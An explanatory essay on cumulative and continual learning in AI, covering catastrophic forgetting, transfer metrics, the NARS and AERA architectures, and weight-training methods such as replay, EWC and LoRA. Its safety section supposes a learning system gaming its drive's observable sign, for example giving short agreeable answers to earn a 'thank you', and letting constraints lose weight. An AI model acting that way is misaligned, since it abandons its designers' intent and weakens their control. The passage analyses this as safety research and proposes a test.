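# Cumulative learning as a route to general intelligence, and the safety of systems that keep gaining skills

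## What cumulative learning is, and how it differs from ordinary training

Cumulative learning means continually integrating new knowledge into one body of knowledge, so that what the learner already knows helps it learn more and is not lost in the process. For example, a person who can drive a car can learn to drive a van in an afternoon without forgetting how to drive the car. Most AI models in use today do not learn this way, because their training ends before people start using them.

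A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to what the developer wants. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained in a few very large rounds. The developer first trains it on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then trains it further so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably (post-training), then stops changing the weights and releases it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's explainer, points out that praising the model for a good answer therefore does not change its weights. If a chatbot seems to remember someone from last week, the software around the model has saved notes in a separate database and can look them up.

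The computer scientist Paul Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, treats pretraining as only an approximation to lifelong learning, because all the learning is finished before real performance begins. He uses the term "cumulative intelligence" for acting rationally in the present and learning across a whole lifetime. A few commercial systems have moved some way from finishing all their learning before use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reports in *Real-time RL for Composer* that it retrains its coding model on data from customers' use and produces a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours.

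### The 2019 definition

*Cumulative Learning* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2019) proposes a definition for a term that had been used for years without an agreed meaning. In short form, a cumulative learner uses a unified body of knowledge to "continually and recursively integrate new information from many contexts" into that same body. The most important word is "unified". By default, the learner works to integrate new information whether or not it agrees with what the learner already holds. It replaces what was wrong, extends what was right and generalises where it can, reducing many separate observations to a smaller set of broadly useful ones.

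They then list the dimensions along which such learners can differ. (They count fourteen, but the list runs from a to o, which makes fifteen.) The dimensions fall into three groups, and a delivery robot that has learned its way around a city can illustrate each.

*Memory management* covers storing, recalling, forgetting and compressing knowledge, combining old knowledge with new, and replacing worse knowledge with better. If the robot's usual bridge closes, a good cumulative learner updates that one route and keeps everything else it knows about the city, while a poor one stores both "the bridge is quickest" and "the bridge is closed" and acts on whichever it happens to retrieve.

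*Timing* covers how many things the system can learn at once or in succession, and how finely it can take in and unify new information. At one extreme, a learner updates its current model from a single new observation, without revisiting older data. At the other, it needs the whole data set again. A robot of the first kind avoids the bridge that same afternoon, while one of the second kind avoids it only after the next retraining. A system can also take in and unify information at different rates. For example, the robot might log the closure at once but rework its routes only overnight.

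*Generality* covers the kinds of data and knowledge the learner can use, whether it applies knowledge in new contexts, whether it gets better at learning, and whether new information improves what it already knew. The robot does well on generality if it learns from the closure how traffic shifts when any crossing shuts, and then corrects its estimates for streets it learned months ago.

All of these dimensions describe a learner from the outside, without specifying the mechanism. They also have no thresholds, so they can be used to profile a system but not to decide whether it counts as a cumulative learner. Thórisson and colleagues concede that the dimensions overlap, and that separating them cleanly would require a proper theory of learning, which nobody has.

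### Neighbouring terms

In multi-task learning, a system learns several tasks together, usually with the number of tasks known in advance and the same form of input for each. In transfer learning, it uses knowledge from a source task to help with a target task, typically in one deliberate step just before it starts on the target. A cumulative learner has no such step, because from the start it stores everything it learns in a form it can use for later tasks.

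Lifelong learning and continual learning are closer to cumulative learning. Both concern a sequence of tasks of unknown length, and researchers often use the two terms interchangeably, as Zhao, Tu and colleagues note in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a test for AI agents. But many lifelong learning systems treat one task as finished before they begin the next, and many are told when the switch happens. Thórisson and colleagues object that the world seldom supplies such boundaries. It is unclear, for example, whether playing tennis against Roger Federer is a different task from playing against Rafael Nadal, or whether switching to doubles or squash starts a new one. A cumulative learner has to work out for itself which old knowledge applies.

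*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), identifies three mostly unstated assumptions that classical continual learning methods shared: learning happens in a training stage before deployment, the model's weights store what it has learned, and gradient-based training changes those weights. Agents built on language models can depart from all three assumptions.

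### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network on something new can sharply reduce its earlier abilities. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that learning a second task could overwrite what a network had learned from the first.

Training on a new task can worsen performance on an old one because both tasks use the same weights. Training computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the error fastest, and takes a small step in the opposite direction. Let $g$ be the gradient for the new task, $g_k$ the gradient for an old task, and $\alpha$ the step size. A step for the new task changes the error on the old one by roughly $-\alpha\langle g, g_k\rangle$. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients broadly agree and negative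 when they conflict. If they conflict, the error on the old task rises, and ordinary training does not check for this.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, isolated the effect of training order. They trained a small network on twenty tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different fixed angle. The network reached 89% accuracy after five passes over the shuffled examples from all the tasks. When a network of the same design was trained on the tasks one after another, with five passes over each, it ended at 43%, lower than the 53% reached with a single pass over each.

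Language models also forget, though the evidence needs more careful reading. In work reviewed by Hou and colleagues, Luo and others found that domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as instruction training went on, and that the decline grew with model size between one and seven billion parameters (weights). That range is too narrow and too low to support a forecast for the largest models. A benchmark called TRACE showed that training on a series of new tasks eroded general ability, instruction-following and safety alignment, so a model can lose the safe behaviour its developer trained into it. However, Zheng and others found that part of the measured loss is "spurious forgetting", in which the network keeps the knowledge but loses its alignment to the task, and a developer can reverse this loss. A fall in test scores alone therefore does not show that a model has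 permanently lost anything.

Average scores can also hide forgetting. A model that scores 80 out of 100 both before and after a training stage may have lost fifteen correct answers and gained fifteen others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) instead measures forgetting by counting the questions a model answered correctly before the stage and incorrectly after it. *CapTrack* (2026) adds that most earlier studies tested only a small fraction of the capabilities that matter in real use.

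Any learner must balance stability, which preserves old knowledge, against plasticity, which lets it acquire new knowledge. A released model with fixed weights has complete stability and no plasticity, while the network that learned the rotated digits in sequence had plasticity but little stability. (Networks can also suffer loss of plasticity, a declining ability to learn anything new after long training.) Freezing some weights or rehearsing old examples shifts the balance toward stability, but takes more space and time as the system learns more. Thórisson and colleagues point out that a learner with finite memory has to forget something, and should forget what it needs least.

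### Forward and backward transfer

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on later tasks, and backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave both a formula that is still in use. Train a model on $T$ tasks in order, and after each one test it on all of them. Let $R_{i,j}$ be its accuracy on task $j$ just after it has finished training on task $i$, and let $\bar{b}_i$ be the accuracy of an untrained network on task $i$. Then

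$$\text{Backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

$$\text{Forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i} - \bar{b}_i\right)$$

Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each task with the accuracy right after the model learned it. Large negative values are catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer compares accuracy on each task just before the model trains on it with what an untrained network would get, so it measures a head start. Take three tasks, with accuracies in per cent:

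| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | not needed | 20 | 20 |
| After training on task 1 | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| After training on task 2 | 60 | 85 | 35 |
| After training on task 3 | 50 | 70 | 90 |

Task 1 fell from 80 to 50 and task 2 from 85 to 70, so

$$\text{Backward transfer} = \frac{(50-80)+(70-85)}{2} = -22.5 \text{ points.}$$

Before any training on it, task 2 stood at 30 against an untrained 20, and task 3 stood at 35 against 20, so

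$$\text{Forward transfer} = \frac{(30-20)+(35-20)}{2} = +12.5 \text{ points.}$$

What this learner already knows gives it a head start on new tasks, but it then forgets much of what it learned earlier. A cumulative learner would also need backward transfer that is positive or close to zero. For comparison, the network that learned the rotated digits in sequence, with five passes per task, had a backward transfer of −40 points.

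Forward transfer has more than one definition, which matters when comparing papers. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) compares a learner's accuracy after training on each task with that of a separate model trained only on that task. Suppose the separate models would reach 88 on both task 2 and task 3. The learner in the table reached 85 and 90, so its forward transfer is $\frac{(85-88)+(90-88)}{2} = -0.5$. The learner did have a head start, but this did not improve its average accuracy after training.

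### Where an agent can keep what it learns

A language-model agent is a model together with software that lets it act over many steps, and it has more places to keep things than a bare network does. The 2026 sequence of essays *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, lists five:

- the weights, if someone goes on training them after release;
- the context window, the text a model can process at one time, which might hold a long record of the agent's earlier attempts;
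- a memory bank, a store outside the weights from which the agent retrieves records of past experience;
- the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools, memory and working loop, and which the agent or a developer might rewrite so that the agent plans before it acts;
- the tools, as when an agent writes a small program and keeps it for later jobs.

Subramani and colleagues call an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, meaning changes made in use that still affect it later. An *effective* continual learner does so constantly, learns useful knowledge and capabilities efficiently from those updates, and does not catastrophically forget what it could already do. They distinguish reverting, as when an agent starts a new session without last week's lesson, from forgetting, as when a weight update overwrites its ability to do arithmetic. Persistence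 is also a matter of degree, since a lesson held in a very long context may last as long as the job needs it. Extra computation on one question does not count as continual learning because, as Hou and colleagues observe, searching through many candidate answers can improve a single reply but usually leaves the system unchanged.

This is a much weaker requirement than the 2019 one. An agent that appends a line to a text file after each job counts as a continual learner. In the terms of Thórisson and colleagues, it has stored something but has not necessarily unified the new line with the old ones.

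Zhao and colleagues put the weights and everything outside them into one equation:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $s$ for whatever the agent retains outside them, $e$ for the experience available at that stage, and $U$ for the procedure that turns experience into changes. With fixed weights, $\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n$ and all the learning goes into $s$. The equation also distinguishes accumulating knowledge from recursive self-improvement, two things people often confuse. An agent that accumulates knowledge of its tasks changes $\theta$ or $s$ under the same $U$. In recursive self-improvement, what the agent retains also improves $U$, which makes later improvements easier.

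A system that stores what it learns outside its weights must still balance stability and plasticity. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds the same tension in external memory. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how it can arise when a coding agent learns a repair rule from one kind of bug and saves it to a shared memory, and the rule later appears in its instructions for a different kind of bug. Weights and external memory can also work together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports findings suggesting that further training of the weights can refine how an agent uses retained experience.

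### Growth within a system and progress between models

A company's new model can often do things its last one could not, but this progress between generations need not involve cumulative learning. The gain may come from a new training run on the old material plus more, without using anything from the previous model's months of use. Growth within one system means that the same system improves because of what happened to it while people were using it. A rise in benchmark scores from one release to the next is not evidence of this kind of growth.

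The line between cumulative learning and ordinary training is blurry. Every five hours, Cursor produces a new checkpoint whose weights have been trained on experience from use. But the developer runs the training and each checkpoint is a distinct version, so the process looks like a very fast series of small model generations. By contrast, an agent that edits its own memory between jobs has no release at which anyone would naturally stop and test it.

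People disagree about how much cumulative learning a general intelligence needs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Transformer, calls the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and does not expect a solution within the next few years. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, also quoted there, thinks that scaling up existing systems will be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. People also disagree about how to build it. Thórisson and colleagues want an architecture designed for cumulative learning from the start, and offer their own systems, NARS and AERA, as first steps. Others would keep training a neural network's weights after release, with protection against forgetting. A third group would leave the weights alone and let an agent build up records and skills outside them. This is close to what *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*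 (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes as the field's prevailing view, that continual learning is largely a problem of managing context.

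## The case for an architecture built for cumulative learning

Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University and Pei Wang of Temple University think that AI researchers have been studying cumulative learning in pieces that will not fit together later. Separate groups work on catastrophic forgetting, transfer, and learning from few examples, and each builds its method on assumptions that suit its own problem. Thórisson and colleagues call it "infeasible to join disparate mechanisms, based on incompatible theoretical foundations", into one coherent system. They therefore want a single system that handles all these problems.

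A common defence against forgetting freezes the weights that an old task relies on, so someone has to say when that task ended. Sheikhlar, Thórisson and Eberding point out in *Autonomous Cumulative Transfer Learning* that most transfer methods leave a programmer to decide what to carry over. A robot that meets unlabelled situations all day has nobody to do either job. The two methods can also conflict, because the frozen weights may hold something that a new lesson should correct.

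Sheikhlar and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a learner that cannot work out how a new task resembles an old one. They trained a standard reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards, to balance a pole on a moving cart, then reversed the direction in which its pushes acted. Nothing else changed, yet relearning the task took about four times as long as learning it originally. They tested only one learner on one toy problem, and did not test their own kind of architecture in the same way.

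The incompatibility argument is too broad if taken literally. Engineers often join parts that work on different principles, and one of the group's own systems uses an off-the-shelf speech recogniser. The argument is more convincing for memory, transfer and forgetting, because all three act on the same stored knowledge. A system cannot sensibly choose what to forget without estimating what will be useful later, which is already a judgement about transfer.

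### NARS: weighing evidence that is never complete

Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) starts from the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources: a real system has to act without all the facts it needs, and without the time or memory to use all the facts it has. NARS therefore treats no statement about the world as certain. Each statement carries two numbers that summarise the evidence so far. If $w$ is the number of relevant cases and $w^+$ the number that support the statement, its frequency $f$ and confidence $c$ are

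$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+1}$$

Frequency is the share of cases that were positive. Confidence depends only on the number of cases, and it approaches 1 without reaching it. Suppose a ferry left on time on four of five mornings, so that $f = 0.80$ and $c = 0.83$. One more morning will move the frequency either down to 4/6 or up to 5/6, a range of 0.17, which equals $1 - c$. Higher confidence therefore means a narrower range for the frequency after the next case.

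When a second body of evidence bears on the same statement, NARS revises the statement by pooling the cases. Say another passenger's record, covering different mornings, has the ferry on time once in three:

| | On time | Mornings | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First record | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Second record | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 5 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The pooled frequency is closer to the first record's because that record has more cases. Confidence rises above both earlier values, even though their frequencies differ, because the pooled record contains more evidence. The system doesn't need to keep the individual mornings, since $w = c/(1-c)$ recovers the number of cases from the confidence. But if both records include the same morning, pooling wrongly counts it twice. Pooling also weighs all cases equally, so if the ferry company changed its timetable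 between the two records, the pooled frequency describes neither timetable.

Revising one statement in NARS leaves the others in place, unlike a training step in a neural network. Thórisson and colleagues distinguish two ways that NARS can forget. It can lower a statement's priority, which saves time, or remove the statement, which saves memory. However, NARS can only take input in a format it recognises. It can accept a statement on any subject, but a camera's output would first have to be converted into statements.

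### AERA: growing from a seed

Thórisson's group built the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA) to control machinery in real time. An AERA system starts from a seed, a small amount of code and knowledge that its designers write by hand. According to *Cumulative Learning With Causal-Relational Models* (Thórisson and Talbot, 2018), the seed needs at least a top-level goal (which the group calls a drive), a model linking that goal to something the system can observe, a model of something it can change, and one basic action.

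Everything the system learns after that takes the form of small causal models of the form "if A happens, B will follow", where A and B are patterns. The system uses each model to predict B when it observes A, and also to plan: if B is its goal, it sets A as a sub-goal, then looks for a model that leads to A, and continues backward until it reaches a command it can carry out. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), the main technical report on AERA, describes planning and learning as two results of running these same models, with no separate planner or learning module.

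AERA looks for new models when something surprises it, either because a prediction failed or because it reached a goal in a way that no model predicted. It goes through its recent inputs, sets aside those that existing models already account for, and builds candidate models from the rest, on the rough rule that what came earlier may have caused what came later. Many of these guesses will be wrong, so the system scores each model by its record. If a model has made $e$ predictions and $e^+$ of them came true,

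$$\text{reliability} = \frac{e^+}{e+1}$$

This equals frequency times confidence in NARS. A model that was right four times out of five scores 0.67, and one that was right 80 times out of 100 scores 0.79. The likelihood of a plan or a chain of predictions is the product of the reliabilities of its steps.

Nivel and colleagues illustrate generalisation with a system learning which bus goes to Reykjavik University. It sees two yellow number 19 buses go there, each with a different licence plate. It keeps the values the two cases share and replaces the plate with a variable, which gives the rule "yellow, number 19, any plate". When it then sees a yellow 14 and a yellow 15 go elsewhere, it forms a competing rule that yellow buses in general do not go to the university, with an exception for the 19. If the plate keeps proving irrelevant, the system switches to a simpler model that ignores plates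 and needs less computation.

The system deletes unreliable models in two stages. When a model's reliability falls below a first threshold, the system keeps scoring its predictions but stops using them, so the model can recover if the world changes back. If its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold, the system deletes it. The system can also delete the models that have gone unused the longest.

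The group's main argument that AERA will learn causes rather than correlations also rests on this two-way use of models. Suppose A causes both B and C, which always appear together. The model "B leads to C" then predicts correctly, but a system that uses it to try to prevent C will remove B, and C will happen anyway. Thórisson and Talbot argue that such failures eliminate the false models and leave only "A leads to B" and "A leads to C". This works only if the learner can intervene or watch someone else do so. If it always sees B and C together and nobody ever disturbs either, it cannot tell the causal model from the false one.

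The group uses "bounded recursive self-improvement" to mean the feedback between these processes. Better models lead to better plans, which direct attention to the events that matter for the goals, and this attention leads to better models. The bounds are the system's mission, its limited computing resources, and the parts of itself that it can never rewrite. This is narrower than the self-improvement of a coding agent that rewrites its own program, because AERA's basic algorithms for building and scoring models stay fixed.

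### What AERA has learned to do

The group's best-known demonstration is a system called S1, which learned to take part in an interview by watching two people hold one. The people met as avatars in a virtual room with objects on a table between them. S1 received their head and arm movements from motion trackers, their words from Microsoft's speech recogniser, and the pitch and pauses of their speech from another program. Its task was to take either person's place and carry on the interaction in the same way.

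Nivel and colleagues ran two experiments. In the pilot, an interviewer told an interviewee to pick up and move cubes and spheres, using fixed sentence fragments such as "take the cube" and "put it there". There were five objects, the interviewee did not speak, and S1 had several minutes of interaction to learn from. Its seed already contained four commands (move hand, grab, release, point at) and models of what those commands do. In the second, the interviewee talked about the properties of objects in a conversation on recycling, with more gestures and more complex language, drawn from a list of 100 permitted words. They report that S1 learned real-time dialogue with humans, combining speech and gesture, by observation. Thórisson and Talbot add that the group's methods learned grammatically correct language.

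The result was unusual in 2013 for a system with so little built-in knowledge, and S1 had to learn words, gestures and timing together. It is weaker evidence for *cumulative* learning. Each experiment had its own seed, and the first required only a subset of what the second required. Neither tested whether S1 could go on to learn something quite different and retain its interview skills. Years later, Sheikhlar and colleagues wrote that an analysis of how well AERA and NARS transfer knowledge "remains to be done".

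The evidence for self-improvement is weaker still. AERA can record and model its own operation, and the group had implemented this, but S1 did not use it to control itself. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a review of 114 studies of self-improving systems, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) argue that a better final system does not show that the improvement process got better. To show that, a researcher would have to run an earlier and a later version of the process from the same starting point, with the same budget, and compare the results. For AERA, this could mean giving a new task to a fresh S1 and to one that has modelled its own learning for a month, with the same knowledge of the subject in both.

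The project has recorded no later result on the scale of the interview. OpenAERA's *Publications* lists nothing after 2020 under evaluation and demonstration, and the entries in that category about what AERA itself learned date from 2014. The newest papers on the whole list are from 2023, one on systems that explain themselves and one on causal reasoning under uncertainty. Thórisson credits AERA on his university web page with demonstrating transfer learning and "life-long scalability", but he and Talbot describe generality and scaling as open questions in their 2018 paper, which is the better guide to what the group has established.

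### The safety case

The group argues that such systems would be safer for several reasons. One is that people can read what the system knows. They can inspect a model such as "yellow, number 19, any plate" in a way that they can't inspect a network's weights. Thórisson (2021) makes the same point about goals in *The 'Explanation Hypothesis' in General Self-Supervised Learning*, arguing that only a goal with an explicit description can be compared with others, modified, put on hold or abandoned. Another reason is that the designers set the drives in the seed. Nivel and colleagues don't let the system rewrite how it manages its motivations, because a system that could do so might escape its designers' constraints.

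The group also wants control over how a system grows. *Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015) argues for gradual teaching, and *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) takes up tested self-modification. Thórisson and Talbot describe a concrete way to do such testing. The system puts new variants of a model in a separate set and checks what each would have predicted, while the current models continue to control its actions. A variant joins the working set only if it does better than the original and does not interfere with neighbouring models. The check covers only situations that have come up so far, so a variant can pass and still fail in an unusual one.

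*Requirements for General Intelligence* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2018) applies these ideas to the spacing of arriving aircraft in air traffic control. Serious errors are unacceptable in this work and the rules can change from one day to the next, so a learning system would have to take on one task at a time, beside a human. The paper derives 19 requirements from this example. For instance, the user must be able to switch off any learned task individually, the system must alert a human when its confidence is low, and if the minimum distance between aircraft changes, telling the system should ideally be enough.

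They then rated eight approaches. NARS and AERA received full marks on every requirement except tracing decisions, where both got partial marks, while deep neural networks failed "virtually every" one. They rated the designs on paper, without running any of the systems on air traffic, and one of the two raters had helped to build AERA. Their verdict on neural networks is also dated. They ruled out learning from a single example during operation, but language models now routinely pick up a new task from one or two examples in their context window, though they lose it when the session ends.

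Readability has limits too. Bieger and Thórisson concede that a NARS reasoning trace can grow too long for a person to follow. An AERA system in use may hold thousands of models, and an inspector cannot learn what they will do in combination by reading each one.

The 2013 design is also in tension with the 2018 requirements. The "endogenous" in AERA's name means that no outside operator can control the system directly. Operators can only give it indirect instructions, which it evaluates using what it knows, as a person would. An air traffic controller who wants to switch off one task needs more direct control than this.

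### Do fixed drives keep their meaning?

A drive such as "keep operating successfully" describes a state that the system can never observe, so the designers also write a model that links the drive to something the system can observe. In the interview experiments, one drive was to please the interviewer, and its observable sign was the interviewer saying "thank you" or asking another question. The drive and its sign can stay unchanged for as long as the system runs.

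The behaviours that produce the sign can change. A beginner may get a "thank you" only by answering the question. A more experienced system might discover that short, agreeable answers bring the next question sooner, or that interviewers say "thank you" to cut off someone who rambles. It would still satisfy its drive as specified, but it would no longer be doing what the designers intended. In S1 the sign itself was at least stable, because a fixed speech recogniser detected the words. A drive to keep people safe would be harder to keep stable. If the system learns for itself what counts as a person or a danger, the drive's practical meaning changes whenever those concepts do.

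The way AERA resolves conflicts between goals adds a second problem. Designers can write a constraint as a drive, but nothing in the mechanism makes it absolute. Before acting on a sub-goal, the system simulates the consequences. If its models predict no harm to any other goal, it goes ahead. A constraint therefore offers no protection against a violation the system fails to foresee. If the models do predict a conflict, the system compares the expected values of the two goals, which depend on how urgent each is and how likely the system is to achieve it. A constraint with a distant deadline would score low on urgency. Nivel and colleagues also list lowering the priority of some drives as one way an overloaded system could cope. So even if the text of every drive is fixed, its weight depends partly on learned models and current workload.

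The best reply is that these faults would be visible because the goals are explicit. An engineer could find the chain of models that connects a curt answer to "pleasing the interviewer" and see what went wrong. That is an advantage over a system whose goals nobody can locate, provided that someone looks and the chain is short enough to follow. Researchers could test both the risk and the reply by letting a system learn for months under fixed drives and regularly putting it in situations where the sign and the intention conflict, such as an interviewer who says "thank you" to bad answers. They would record which one the system follows and whether inspectors, looking only at its models, predicted any change.

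### Why the demonstrations have stayed small

Demonstrations are scarce partly for practical reasons. Bieger and Thórisson estimated that a graduate student would need about a year, with expert help, to adapt NARS to their project, and they describe AERA as less well documented and difficult to use. The field has only a handful of specialists, which limits how much it can demonstrate, whatever the merits of its ideas.

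But there are also technical reasons to expect trouble. The 2013 version of AERA could learn only linear relations between quantities and had to approximate anything more complex by applying them repeatedly. Because likelihoods multiply along a chain, ten models that are each 0.9 reliable give a combined likelihood of only 0.35. The system can compress a well-used chain into a single model, which helps with routines but not with long plans it has never tried. S1 also depended on other programs to turn sound and movement into words and coordinates, and on its designers to choose the categories. Much of the difficulty of learning about the world lies in that step, which is where neural networks have done best.

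*Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning* (Thórisson, 2020) claims that a seed-programmed system can learn about any phenomenon, but only if the new phenomenon shares at least one observable or inferred feature with what the system already knows. This condition is easy to meet with cubes on a table. Only larger trials can show how much a system can learn from a small seed before a designer has to extend the seed.

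Thórisson wrote in 2021 that machines of this kind were still "mostly at the theoretical or blueprint stage", and expected them to become common in industrial automation over the next few decades. The record so far is equally consistent with an idea that has had too little engineering and one that does not scale. To tell these apart, someone would have to give one AERA or NARS system a long series of unrelated tasks, without changing its code or seed, and measure whether each new task became easier to learn and whether the system could still do the old ones.

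## The case for continued learning in the weights

A second group of researchers would keep training existing neural networks after release. Dwarkesh Patel made the practical case for this in a June 2025 essay, *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, and found the models mediocre at jobs such as rewriting transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors started out no better than the models, but became valuable because they built up context, examined their failures and picked up small improvements with practice. A model starts every session at the same level.

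Patel compares writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone to a line of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes notes for the next one. However good the notes become, nobody will play well after only reading them. He grants that models improve within a session, but the improvement is lost when the session ends or when software condenses it into a summary. He found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid optimisations he had worked out with it earlier, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

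That is one person's experience with models that are now more than a year old, and better summaries would have preserved the optimisations. The saxophone example is harder to answer, because it suggests that some skills can't be conveyed in words.

### Systems A, B and M

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) compare AI training with how children learn. A toddler with a new toy may shake it, watch another child use it, or listen to an adult, and decides for itself when to switch. In AI, engineers make those decisions. They collect the data, choose what to reward and fix the order of the training stages, and after release the model learns "essentially nothing". Larger training sets don't solve this, because the real world keeps changing and always contains rare cases that the data missed.

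They propose an architecture with three parts. System A learns by observation, like an infant attuning to the sounds of its native language. It handles large amounts of data well, but it cannot choose what data to seek next and has trouble telling causes from correlations. System B learns by acting, like a child learning to walk. It can discover new solutions, but it needs a great many attempts. Each system can make up for the other's weakness. In one example they cite, a program first learned to compress raw pixels into a compact description. It then learned Atari games just as well as a program that was given the state of the game in hand-written form.

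System M is a controller that decides which kind of learning to use and what data to pass between Systems A and B, automating work that engineers now do by hand. To build it, Dupoux and colleagues suggest copying evolution. An outer process would adjust System M and the starting state of A and B, and an inner process would let each resulting agent learn through a simulated lifetime. They have not built the full system. Like Thórisson and Wang, they want one integrated learner, but they would make its parts from neural networks.

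### Could a context window hold a new field?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more theoretical argument in his essay on imitation and continual learning. When a person masters a subject, their brain changes, and they use the changed brain to learn the next subject. A model with fixed weights has to keep everything new in its context window. This works for a fact or a company's style guide, but Byrnes doubts that it works for whole new fields, where each idea depends on a fluent command of many earlier ones. If a model's training text had never mentioned linear algebra, someone could paste a textbook into its context, but the model would have had no practice with any of it, and the next field built on linear algebra would need a second textbook on top of the first.

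He also argues that a model cannot get around this by imitating people who learn. To predict what a learner will do after a million steps of practice, a network would have to work out how those steps changed the learner. A network with fixed weights would have to do all that computation while producing its output.

An agent can keep notes and look up the theorem it needs instead of keeping the whole field in view at once, and the developer can train the next model on whatever the field has produced by then. Human experts also use reference books, but they know which book to open because they already understand the subject. It is unclear how much of that understanding notes can replace.

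To test this, researchers could invent a branch of mathematics with several hundred theorems that build on one another, absent from the model's training data and too large for its context window. One copy of the model would train on the material and another would keep notes on it, each using the same amount of compute. Both would then attempt problems that draw on the whole subject.

### Protecting what the network already knows

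Anyone who keeps training a network has to deal with catastrophic forgetting. The simplest protection is replay, which means keeping some of the old training examples and mixing them into each new batch. If a weight update for the new task would raise the error on the old one, the old examples in the batch counteract it.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, Gradient Episodic Memory, uses stored examples more strictly. Before each step it checks whether the gradient $g$ for the new task conflicts with the gradient $g_k$ for an old one, and if so it removes the conflicting part of $g$:

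$$\tilde g = g - \frac{\langle g, g_k\rangle}{\langle g_k, g_k\rangle}\, g_k$$

If $g = (1, -1)$ and $g_k = (0, 1)$, their inner product is $-1$, so they conflict, and the corrected gradient is $(1,-1) + (0,1) = (1, 0)$. The update still changes the first weight but leaves the second unchanged. With several old tasks, the method uses the gradient closest to $g$ that conflicts with none of them.

Replay also works on language models of a useful size. Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, combined replay with a learning rate that rises again for the new data and then falls. Models of up to ten billion weights trained this way on large new bodies of text ended up about as good as models retrained from scratch on the old and new text together. This is good evidence that a developer can update a model in large batches,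 but much weaker evidence that a model can learn from one afternoon's work. Replay also requires keeping the old data, which may be private or belong to another company.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no stored examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. It adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

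- $L_{\text{new}}(\theta)$ is the error on the new task, which ordinary training would minimise on its own.
- $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of the old task, and $\theta_i$ is its value now. Squaring the difference penalises movement in either direction, and penalises one large move more than several small ones.
- $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on weight $i$. It is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the network's outputs as that weight changes, a quantity that statisticians call Fisher information.
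- $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The half is there for convenience, since it cancels when one takes the derivative.

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value, and important weights have stiffer springs. Let $\lambda = 10$, and suppose the new task would move two weights by 0.5 each. If the first has $F = 4$ and the second has $F = 0.01$, their penalties are $5 \times 4 \times 0.25 = 5$ and $5 \times 0.01 \times 0.25 = 0.0125$. The network will therefore learn the new task mostly by changing the second weight.

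Kirkpatrick and colleagues used EWC to train one network on a series of Atari games. It learned several games without forgetting earlier ones, though it did not perform as well as a separate network for each game. EWC has two weaknesses for a system learning on the job. It estimates each weight's importance separately and only at the old solution, so the estimate gets worse as the weights move away from that solution together. The original version also needs a signal that a task has ended, so that it can record $\theta^*$ and $F$. *Three Scenarios for Continual Learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) found that EWC failed when a network had to infer which task an example belonged to, while replay still worked.

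A third method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. The rank, $r$, is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of 32 means training $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 32 = 262{,}144$ numbers, about 1.6% of the original 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model, while adding $BA$ into $W$ makes the change permanent. The technique is still in everyday use. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes a rank-32 adapter that turns a 27-billion-weight model into a coding agent with strong benchmark results.

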